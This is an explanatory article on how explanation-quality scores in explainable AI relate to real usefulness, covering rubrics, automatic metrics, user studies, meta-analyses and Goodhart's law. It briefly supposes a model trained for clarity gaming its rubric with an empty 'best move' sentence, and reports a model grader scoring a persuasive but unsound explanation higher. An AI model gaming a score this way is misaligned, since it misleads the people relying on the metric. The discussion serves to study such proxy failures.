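# Explanation-quality scores as proxies for usefulness, and how Goodhart's law applies to them

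## What explanation-quality scores are and what they are used to predict

An explanation-quality score is a number that rates how good an explanation is. In artificial intelligence, the explanation usually accompanies a model's output, such as a loan refusal, a diagnosis or a recommended chess move. A formula, a person or another model assigns the score. Developers use these scores to compare explanation methods, to choose which text a user will see and, increasingly, to train models. Most of these uses assume that the score predicts usefulness, meaning the measured benefit to whoever uses the explanation, such as more accurate decisions or better performance later on. Because usefulness takes time and money to measure, people use the score as a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for it.

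Explanations can differ in how much they help people learn even when people's ratings of them do not differ significantly. In a chess experiment reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers learned two tactics, forks and pins, with an assistant that recommended moves. When participants in one group went wrong during practice, they saw the right move and a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous." This is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but adds nothing, since participants already knew that the assistant had picked the best move. For the same puzzle, another group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help, earning a higher score for fewer moves and less time. The group that had read about forks and pins had a mean score of 0.129, significantly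 higher than the placebic group's 0.102 (p = 0.024). The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much explanatory power they saw in the sentences.

The experiment is small. After the researchers discarded unfinished, very slow and error-strewn attempts, 208 of 371 test attempts remained, from 70 people. The better group did not significantly beat a third group that had read no explanations (0.110). But *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up, found the same split. People with informative explanations were more accurate and earned higher bonuses, while satisfaction was equivalent.

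Shymanski and colleagues used no rubric (a written list of criteria for grading the sentences), and a rubric that ranks the two sentences in the wrong order is easy to invent. For example, a grader could mark each sentence from 1 to 5 for clarity to a beginner, brevity and new information, with clarity counting most. The empty sentence is perfectly clear and very short, while the other uses a chess term. With the weights given below, the empty sentence scores 4.33 and the other 3.67, even though the reader who got the other sentence plays better.

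### Three things that go by the name of explanation

Much of the research concerns explanations of a model's decisions. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the explanation might list the inputs that most affected the decision, or describe the smallest change that would have reversed it. A good explanation of this sort has to be true of the model.

Other explanations describe a model's internal parts. Researchers look inside a neural network for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular things in the input, and give each a short label, such as "names of months". The label is a claim about when the feature will be active.

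The third kind of explanation is an answer written for users about something outside the model, such as why a delivery schedule breaks a constraint, why a program crashed, or why one drug interacts with another. The chess sentences are of this kind, because "This forks the king and rook" is true of the board whether or not the program that chose the move represents forks. A score designed for one of these three kinds can therefore be irrelevant to another.

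### How the scores are made

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed explanation-quality scores that need no human participants. It found 362 publications that had each proposed a new score or a variant, and sorted the results into 41 groups of metrics. Few of these metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good, and the review found no consensus on when to use which.

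The largest group, with 119 references, compares an explanation with a known right answer, often one written by people. Suppose an annotator marks four words in a film review as the reasons it is negative, and the explanation highlights five words, including three of those four. Together they pick out six different words, so the overlap is three out of six, or 0.5.

Another large group of scores (75 references) is based on removing parts of the input. If an explanation ranks certain words as decisive for a spam filter, deleting those words should change the filter's output more than deleting others. For example, if the filter's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the top-ranked words are deleted, but only to 0.8 when random words are deleted, the top-ranked words include some that the filter relies on. The test can mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because removing one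 may not change the output even though the model uses it.

These two methods measure different properties. Removal tests aim to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Overlap with human references leans towards measuring plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. For example, an image classifier might label photographs as birds because it has learned to look for sky. A heat map that highlights the sky would then be faithful, but a reader would find an unfaithful one that highlights the bird more convincing. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, a faithful explanation of a model that relies on odd cues will score badly against human annotations, and a person who sees the odd heat map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

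The usual test of a label on an internal feature is to have a second model read only the label and predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word of new text. The automated interpretability score is high when the predictions track the recorded activity. If a feature labeled "names of months" also responds to weekdays, the second model will fail to predict those responses and the score will drop.

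Explanations in ordinary prose are harder to score by formula. Dembinsky and colleagues found reported use on natural-language explanations for only two of their 41 groups. Graders now score these explanations with rubrics instead. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can each check independently. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which break quality into yes-or-no items, and treat the single overall score as a precursor to both.

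In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), a typical analytic case, two language models graded written explanations of a forecasting model's predictions from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay users, insight into the model and helpfulness. The helpfulness score is a grader's judgment of whether the text would help someone, so it can be high even if the text has helped nobody.

### Turning several marks into one number

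Most rubrics end in a composite score. If criterion *k* has mark *s<sub>k</sub>* and weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, the general form is a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The invented chess rubric gives clarity a weight of 3, brevity 2 and new information 1. The empty sentence gets marks of 5, 5 and 1, so S = (15 + 10 + 1) / 6 = 4.33. The fork sentence gets 3, 4 and 5, so S = (9 + 8 + 5) / 6 = 3.67. If the weights are changed to 1, 1 and 2, the empty sentence scores 3.00 and the fork sentence scores higher, at 4.25.

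Rubrics in use closely resemble this formula. *OR-Space* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that solve industrial optimisation problems, has a model grade short explanatory answers out of 100. Two dimensions are worth 35 points each, grounding in the supplied files is worth 20, and writing quality is worth 10. A grader can subtract up to 12 points for invented constraints or unsupported claims. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which covers explanations of software failures, the score is the number of criteria an explanation meets out of six yes-or-no criteria, so all the weights are equal.

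Some rubrics don't use weights. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a general rubric with eight dimensions, based on the marking of school essays and tested on 26,000 explanations by people and language models. An evaluator first checks that the text states an action and a reason, then makes six yes-or-no checks on grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. A text that fails any of the six is rated bad. Texts that also offer evidence must be plausible, and those that argue a case must make their stance clear. Unlike in a weighted average, strong marks elsewhere cannot make up for a failed check.

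Galvan-Sosa and colleagues wrote this rubric to capture general notions of quality, not for a specific end use. They left out fidelity, their word for faithfulness, because they considered it too specific to the inner workings of AI models. Evaluators note the task, the audience and the goal before they start, but the study tested whether evaluators agreed with one another, not whether readers achieved that goal. On a measure designed for the rubric's nested structure, agreement between the human evaluators averaged 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.878 for the individual checks.

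Reliability is the consistency of a score when the same grader or another grader repeats the grading. Criterion validity is how well the score predicts an outside outcome, in this case usefulness. A count of the words in an explanation is almost perfectly reliable, but nobody would expect it to predict much about how well readers decide. The explanations collected for Rubrik's Cube suggest that quality labels may have a similar problem. Their writers had to answer a question and explain their choice, and the researchers kept the explanations of wrong answers. On the hardest task, grading learners' essays, the language models chose the right grade 47.58% of the time, yet evaluators labelled few explanations bad on any task. A reader who trusted a grade because its explanation was labelled good would often have accepted a wrong grade.

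A high score on one dimension also doesn't guarantee a high score on the dimension that matters for a given use. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model rated explanations of model decisions on eight dimensions. Clarity had the highest average score, while transparency and actionability had the lowest. Actionability, which the placebic chess sentence lacked, also correlated more weakly with the other dimensions.

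### How close an evaluation comes to real use

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use, and most later work uses these levels.

The cheapest level of evaluation uses no human subjects. The evaluator computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally grounded evaluation.

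Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often non-experts, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or they might use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output or work out what would have to change for the model to output something else. The first task records a preference, while the other two have right answers and so test understanding.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in the task it is meant to support. For example, doctors use it to make diagnoses, or students use a system that gives homework hints and then take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people are an important baseline, because doing better than no explanation may be easy.

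They considered evaluation without people most appropriate once someone had validated the proxy, for example in experiments with people, but later practice has often skipped this step. In 2017 they listed the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem. The need for validation is easier to overlook when a model does the grading, because its marks read like a person's. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues place their rubric at the human-grounded level. Two human experts and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, graded 920 of the explanations, but GPT-4o graded a further 4,140 with no people involved.

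### Why people use the scores anyway

Researchers use models to score explanations mainly because experiments with people are slow and expensive. These experiments need participants and often an ethics board's approval, and doctors' or engineers' time is especially hard to get. A model can grade thousands of explanations overnight and do it again after every change to the system. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* uses a model grader because of the expense of large-scale human evaluation, but cautions that the grader still has to be validated against human judgement. For a developer who wants to catch explanations that contradict the data or become incoherent, a model's score may be enough.

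Explanation-quality scores can also be used where there is no ground truth, meaning no record of the right answers. This is the case for a system that predicts the outcome of legal appeals when the law has just changed, or one that proposes scientific findings nobody has tested. *Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) suggests grading such a system's explanations for soundness, clarity and similar dimensions, and treating the result as a proxy for how well the whole system performs. People do something similar when they review a scientific paper or a court's reasoning, judging the evidence and the argument because they cannot look up the answer.

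Groth and colleagues define system performance as the aggregate quality of a system's explanations, so the link between explanation quality and performance is true by definition and untested. In their demonstration, language models wrote deliberately flawed explanations of why an experimental dementia drug works better than the standard one, and other models graded them. The graders mostly detected the flaws. But when one grader, Anthropic's Claude, assessed a clear, persuasive and unsound explanation from the standpoint of a lay reader, its score for soundness rose from 1 to 3 out of 5 and its score for persuasiveness rose from 1 to 4. Nobody compared the scores with how often a system predicts trial outcomes correctly, so the claim that explanation quality reflects performance remains a conjecture.

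### When the measure becomes a target

A further problem appears when people use an explanation-quality score to guide decisions rather than only to observe. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control the economy. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in the same decade. He wrote that school tests can indicate general achievement well under normal teaching, but that when scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching too. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was drawing on Keith Hoskin. These ideas are now all known as Goodhart's law,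 though the evidence doesn't always support a word as strong as "ceases". How much value a measure loses depends on how it fails and how hard people try to raise it.

Some methods explain a refusal by searching for a counterfactual, a similar case that would have been accepted. The search maximises the counterfactual's plausibility and closeness to the original, so Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law against using those same two properties to judge the result. A high score shows that the search worked, but not whether the applicant can do anything with the answer.

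Early results conflict on whether a score predicts usefulness among explanations that nobody has tuned to it. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), people took shorter routes when they had explanations that a model had scored higher. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues found that a highly rated kind of explanation did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they used language models in place of human readers.

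The other question is whether the score still predicts usefulness once people or models try to raise it. They can select the highest-scoring of several existing explanations or systems, or train a model until its explanations score higher. Evidence that the score predicts usefulness when nobody is trying to raise it doesn't settle this question. Suppose clarity marks did predict learning among sentences written by chess coaches. That could well be because coaches who understand a tactic also tend to explain it clearly. A model trained only for clarity doesn't need to understand the tactic, and can get full marks by writing "This is the best move," which is clear but doesn't explain why the move is good.

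## Do high-scoring explanations help the people who read them?

Few researchers have tested directly whether people make better decisions with explanations that have higher automatic scores. More often, one study compares the scores with readers' ratings, and another compares ratings with how well readers perform. Even if both studies find positive correlations, that would not guarantee a positive correlation between the scores and readers' performance.

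The three invented explanations below show how a quality score can be a poor proxy for usefulness. The automatic score measures only brevity. Readers like explanations that are brief and that teach them something, so each reader rating is the sum of the brevity score and the gain on a later test.

| Explanation | Brevity score | Readers' rating | Gain on a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and empty | 4 | 5 | 1 |
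| B: long and informative | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C: long and empty | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The score correlates with the ratings at 0.5, and the ratings correlate with the test gains at 0.5, but the score correlates with the test gains at −0.5. A developer who picked the top-scoring explanation would pick A, which teaches readers no more than C does.

In general, if the correlation between score and rating is *a*, and the correlation between rating and performance is *b*, then the correlation *c* between score and performance must lie in this range:

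$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the range is 0.25 ± 0.75, or −0.5 to 1. This is because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables, and a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. If the score and performance are each 60 degrees from the rating on opposite sides, they are 120 degrees apart, so their correlation is −0.5. If they are on the same side, they can coincide, which gives a correlation of 1.

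*c* is certain to be positive only when *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1, for example when both correlations are above 0.71. If the score is related to performance only through the ratings, *c* equals *ab*, which is 0.25 here. The score would then account for about 6% of the variation in performance.

### From automatic scores to readers' ratings

HotpotQA is a public benchmark that requires question-answering systems to explain their answers. A system receives a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles, and returns an answer and the sentences that support it. For example, to give the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, it needs one sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another that gives the Kalahari's area.

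The benchmark's leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which compares a system's answer and the sentences it selects with those that human annotators chose. Precision is the share of the system's choices that match the annotators', and recall is the share of the annotators' choices that the system found. Joint precision is the answer's precision multiplied by the sentences' precision, joint recall works the same way, and joint-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a system answers correctly but selects one of the annotators' two sentences and one irrelevant sentence, joint precision and joint recall are both 1 × 0.5, so joint-F1 is 0.5.

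*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) compared scores like this with people's ratings of ten systems from the leaderboard. To cover extreme cases, the study added five synthetic systems that combined the annotators' answers and sentences with random ones. Five online workers judged each system, 75 in all, and each saw one system's responses to 25 questions. For every question, they rated how much the explanation helped them decide whether the answer was correct (utility) and how much it helped them understand how the model had reached it (consistency). At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort involved.

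The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between the scores and the ratings. It is the share of system pairs that the score and the rating put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that one pair in four is in opposite orders. Joint-F1 correlated moderately with consistency, but most correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5.

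Earlier studies had also found weak correlations between automatic scores and human ratings. Schuff and colleagues cite Kayser and colleagues (2021), who studied explanations of answers about images and found that the best of ten automatic scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. Clinciu and colleagues (2021) tested 11 scores on explanations of probability models, and the best had a correlation of 0.39. Human ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. If a score has a correlation of 0.39 with ratings, the ratings would need a correlation above 0.92 with performance to guarantee that the score and performance are positively correlated.

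Automatic scores for answers tracked human ratings better than those for explanations did. Schuff and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. It grouped the answer scores with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct, but did not group joint-F1 with any human rating. This may be because a factual question usually has one right answer, while several different selections of sentences might satisfy a reader.

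The gap is easier to see in the synthetic systems. One of them returned exactly the annotators' answers and sentences, so its joint-F1 was 1.00, compared with 0.77 for the best real system. But it tied for ninth out of fifteen on usability, with 83.3 against the best real system's 97.5. Another system gave the right answers but returned all of the supplied text, about 920 words each time, as its explanation. Its joint-F1 was only 0.12, but its usability was slightly higher, at 85.8.

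The usability result is weaker than it looks, because each average comes from five people who each rated usability once. People rated utility for every question, and there the annotators' sentences averaged 6.2 out of 7, close to the highest average, while the full text averaged 5.6.

The system that paired random answers with the annotators' sentences had a joint-F1 of only 0.02, because its answers were nearly always wrong. But people rated its explanations 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide whether the answer was correct. A reader who sees a wrong answer next to the right evidence can reject the answer. The sentences alone scored a perfect 1.00, but that information was lost when the leaderboard's formula merged their score with the score for the answers.

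Schuff and colleagues also examined whether joint-F1 became less informative as more teams competed on it. They calculated its correlation with each human rating among systems from a 12-month window, then moved the window through three years of submissions. The correlations weakened from moderately positive, and some became negative, as Goodhart's law would predict. But the evidence is thin, because there were only ten real systems and each window contained only a few of them.

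The correlations could also have fallen because the later submissions had similar scores. Five of the ten systems had a joint-F1 between 0.71 and 0.77. If the later submissions were clustered this closely, the score could barely distinguish them, and its correlations would have dropped even if no team had exploited a weakness in it. The score still had some value, since the real system with the highest joint-F1 was also the one that people found most usable.

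Metrics for counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. A counterfactual explanation might show that a model would have classed a poisonous mushroom as edible if its odour had been different. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals from models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. About 24 people rated each one for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. They then calculated seven standard metrics for each counterfactual, including how many features it changes and how close it is to real cases in the training data.

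Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven metrics, the trust score, correlated significantly with the average rating. The trust score measures how much closer the counterfactual is to real cases in its new class than to cases in any other class. Its correlation was 0.307, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1.

These pooled figures hide larger correlations that run in opposite directions. Diversity, a metric of how independent the changed features are of one another, correlated negatively with the average rating for mushrooms and positively with the average rating for obesity. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating.

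Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations but more comprehensive explanations of obesity levels. The answer scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers do not mention reversing it, so the preferences could be the opposite. Either way, a developer could not use the result from one dataset to choose explanations for the other.

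Researchers often report several metrics together, hoping to give a fuller picture. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by trying all 127 combinations of the seven metrics in five kinds of statistical model. They measured how well each model predicted ratings of explanations left out of the fitting, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse.

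Linear regression had a mean R² of −1.253, and even the best kind of model, a random forest, had a mean of −0.474. Random forests were better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. But the average was only 0.07, and performance declined once the models used more than three or four metrics. The best result is also probably partly due to luck, since there were 127 attempts on only 25 explanations.

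With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, so it could have missed weak relationships. In both this study and the HotpotQA one, individual raters also agreed only weakly with one another, which limits how strongly any metric can correlate with the ratings. Still, as Liedeker and colleagues argue, a metric that could stand in for human judgment should have shown a large effect.

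### From ratings to performance

Even a score that matched readers' ratings perfectly would be only as informative as the ratings. The chess learners, for example, were not significantly more satisfied with informative sentences than with empty ones. In an earlier experiment, people preferred the explanations that made them more likely to accept an AI's mistakes.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues used photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI system answered correctly for about 75% of the plates and gave one of two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the system had classed as similar, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. Deductive explanations listed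 the main ingredients that the system had recognised. In one error, the list included avocado and bacon, but the plate held apples and beets.

In the first experiment, the researchers told participants the food's true fat content and asked them to use the explanation to predict the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because researchers often use it in place of the decision the AI is meant to support. It is one of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim list under human-grounded evaluation.

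The researchers kept 183 of the 200 participants, all of whom had correctly answered simple questions such as what colour the sky is. Participants predicted the AI's answers with 64% accuracy whether the explanations were inductive or deductive. But 58% trusted the AI more with inductive explanations, and 62% said they would prefer it if they had to judge the fat content of food themselves. Participants also found the deductive explanations more mentally demanding.

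In the second experiment, a new group of people did judge the food themselves. Of the 102 participants the researchers kept, out of 113, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, inductive for half of the plates and deductive for the other half. Another 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 worked without AI. Unlike in the first experiment, most people preferred the AI with deductive explanations, and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, participants were significantly more likely to get the right answer with inductive explanations (p = 0.01).

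| | Inductive (similar plates) | Deductive (ingredient lists) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's answers | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the food | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, because the AI was wrong about only six of the 24 plates. Weighting the last two rows of the table by 0.75 and 0.25 gives 74.3% for inductive explanations and 72.8% for deductive ones. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, deductive explanations would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than one time in six. This result depends on the small difference between 78% and 81%, which was not significant. But the calculation shows that the more useful explanation can change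 with the system's error rate, even if the explanations and their ratings stay the same.

Ratings did match accuracy on the simpler question of whether to give explanations at all. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than people who saw only its answers did (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they were more accurate (74% against 68%). People without AI were right 46% of the time.

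Buçinca and colleagues think that mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting an AI's answer must study the explanation, and they prefer the kind that is easier to follow. People judging a plate of food can accept the AI's answer without doing so. The researchers suspect that these people found the ingredient lists too much work to check and relied on the AI instead, and that they may also have taken the lists as a sign that the AI was competent.

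A small follow-up study fits this account. The researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the food, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of the 11 people preferred inductive explanations.

The main experiments used one simulated AI system and one everyday subject, so the same reversal may not occur elsewhere. The researchers repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results. These results are enough to show that people can prefer the wrong explanation, and that their preferences on a simplified task can differ from their preferences on the real task.

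A more recent study of Shapley values examined both how metrics relate to ratings and how ratings relate to performance. Shapley values use an idea from game theory to divide a model's output among its inputs. For example, a fraud model might put a payment's risk at 0.2 with no information, 0.5 with only the amount, 0.3 with only the country, and 0.9 with both. Adding the amount raises the risk by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The country's value is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.25. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

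Most models need a value for every input, so a researcher has to choose what to fill in for a missing one, such as zero, the average, or values from other cases. Each choice produces a different variant of the method.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants on four public datasets and a set of real card payments. Participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values and short written reasons. They decided whether each case was a risk, reported their confidence and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The study collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. Only five of them were professional fraud analysts, although the researchers stress the involvement of professionals.

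People found some of the variants with the best automatic scores confusing. One variant compares a case only with others whose model output falls within a chosen range. It came first for sparsity (concentrating on few inputs) and on one of two faithfulness tests, but the odds that people would call it clear were about a third lower than average (odds ratio 0.68). The variant that fills in zeros came first on the other faithfulness test but had the lowest clarity, with an odds ratio of 0.57.

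Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then looked at individual cases, controlling for case difficulty and participant experience. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that people find a short list of reasons easier to use.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy too. Compared with no explanation, three of the variants raised the odds of greater confidence by about half, but none reliably improved accuracy. The researchers warn of automation bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This danger is plausible, but they did not report how often people followed the model when it was wrong. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. The clearest variant had an odds ratio of 1.19 with a standard error of 0.23, which is compatible with a moderate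 benefit or a small harm.

### Whether explanations help on average

Pooled results from many experiments show whether people decide better when an AI gives explanations at all. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 effect sizes, or individual comparisons, from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023 and measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

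Hedges' *g* measures each difference in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. Similarly, in the food experiment, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 75% of the time.

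The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, an explanation may do little for readers who cannot recognise a mistake.

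Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less emphasis on explanations, but their result does not show that explanations are useless. They compared experiments with and without explanations, and those experiments also differed in other ways. They also grouped all explanations together without measuring their quality, so the benefits of good explanations and the harm from bad ones could have cancelled out.

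A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), suggests that explanations may help when people are told the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. When people had explanations without feedback, they did worse with the AI than either the person or the AI did alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). With both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but it came from only 24 effect sizes and its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

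None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference. Feedback is still a reasonable explanation, because it lets a reader learn, for example, that the AI tends to be wrong when its explanation mentions a certain ingredient. A reader who never learns the right answers can judge the explanation only by how convincing it seems.

The newest pooled evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, the gain over people working alone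 was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This finding is exploratory. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using a stronger AI. People can also do better with an AI than alone because of its answers rather than its explanations. In the food experiment, the answers alone raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, and explanations added another six.

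### What ratings and metrics can still do

One defence of ratings is that an explanation cannot help people who refuse to read it. Schuff and colleagues write that an explanation that benefits users but that they dislike "will not be used in practice". Suppose one explanation raises a reader's accuracy by ten percentage points but is so tedious that only 30% of people open it, while another raises accuracy by five points and 80% open it. The average gain across everyone is three points for the first and four for the second, so the more popular explanation does more good. Experiments usually show participants the explanation whether or not they want it, so their results leave this effect out.

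This is a good reason to measure ratings, but as Buçinca and colleagues conclude, ratings should complement measures of performance, not replace them. In decision theory, an explanation's value is how much it can improve the expected result of a decision, and a reader can like an explanation that doesn't improve that result.

Stated preferences may not even predict which explanations people will choose to use. In the food experiments, 62% of people who had only predicted the AI's answers said they would rather judge food with inductive explanations, while 63% of those who had judged food preferred deductive ones. To find out whether people will use an explanation, a developer would do better to ask them after they have done the real task, or to record how often they open the explanation.

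Automatic metrics can also be useful without predicting anything about readers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend them as debugging tools for checking whether an explanation reflects the model. In their own study, for example, exact Shapley values took too long to calculate for live fraud checks, so they trained neural networks to estimate them and compared the results with estimates from a slower, more precise method. The two methods agreed on the most important input about 90% of the time for the variant that fills in zeros, but only 53% of the time for a variant that fills in values from counterfactuals.

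An engineer can tell from those numbers alone that the second network needs more work. Participants did not have the numbers, and the counterfactual explanation was one of the three variants that made them more confident.

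## Adding several criteria into one number

Most rubrics combine their marks with a weighted sum. As *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes, developers can use the total to rank responses or as a reward in training. The total can predict usefulness less well than a single mark does, even though it draws on every mark.

### How a total can predict worse than its parts

Suppose a grader marks many explanations on several dimensions, and a researcher measures how much each explanation helped its reader. The researcher standardises each dimension, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation between the composite and usefulness is then:

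$$\mathrm{corr}(C,U) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \rho_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k r_{jk}}}$$

*C* is the composite score, *U* is usefulness, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of dimension *k*. The validity of dimension *k*, *ρ<sub>k</sub>*, is the dimension's correlation with usefulness. The correlation between dimensions *j* and *k* is *r<sub>jk</sub>*, which equals 1 when *j* and *k* are the same dimension.

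The top of the fraction measures how strongly the composite moves with usefulness, and the bottom is the composite's standard deviation. A dimension unrelated to usefulness adds nothing to the top but still adds variation to the bottom. *Composite Scores*, an Individual Psychometrics textbook chapter for clinicians who combine test results, derives the standard deviation step by step.

Suppose a composite gives equal weight to two uncorrelated dimensions, one that correlates 0.4 with usefulness and one that correlates 0. The composite's correlation with usefulness is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, so the first dimension alone predicts usefulness better.

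If the same two dimensions correlate with each other at 0.5, the result falls to 0.4/√3, or 0.23. The dimensions might be new information and polish, for example, with a grader who gives fluent texts higher marks on both. If fluency doesn't help the reader, it is noise in the mark for new information, and adding the mark for polish adds more of it. Subtracting half the polish mark would remove some of this noise and raise the correlation to 0.46, but few people would write a rubric that penalises polish.

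A composite can also predict usefulness better than any of its parts. If three uncorrelated dimensions each have a validity of 0.3, their sum has a validity of 0.9/√3, or 0.52, because each one measures something about usefulness that the others don't.

For two equally weighted dimensions, the total beats the better one only if the weaker one's validity is high enough:

$$\rho_2 > \rho_1\left(\sqrt{2(1+r_{12})}-1\right)$$

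Suppose two dimensions are standardized and added with equal weight, and the better one has a validity (correlation with usefulness) of 0.4. The sum predicts usefulness better than that dimension alone only if the other's validity is more than 0.17 when the two are uncorrelated, or more than 0.29 when they correlate at 0.5.

Overlap of this size is common. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 among three measures of how simple an explanation is. If three such measures each had a validity of 0.3 and correlated at 0.6, their composite would have a validity of only 0.35. Two of the study's faithfulness metrics showed no correlation with the other faithfulness metrics. These two might capture something the others miss or might be noise, and a developer can't tell which without measuring an outcome.

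### Why stated weights can mislead

Most rubrics add marks without standardising them, so a dimension on which marks vary widely has more influence than its weight implies. Suppose clarity has a weight of 3 and new information a weight of 1, but the grader finds nearly everything clear, so that marks for clarity have a standard deviation of 0.4 and marks for new information 1.5. Clarity then contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the spread of totals and new information contributes 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so new information affects the ranking more, despite having a third of the weight.

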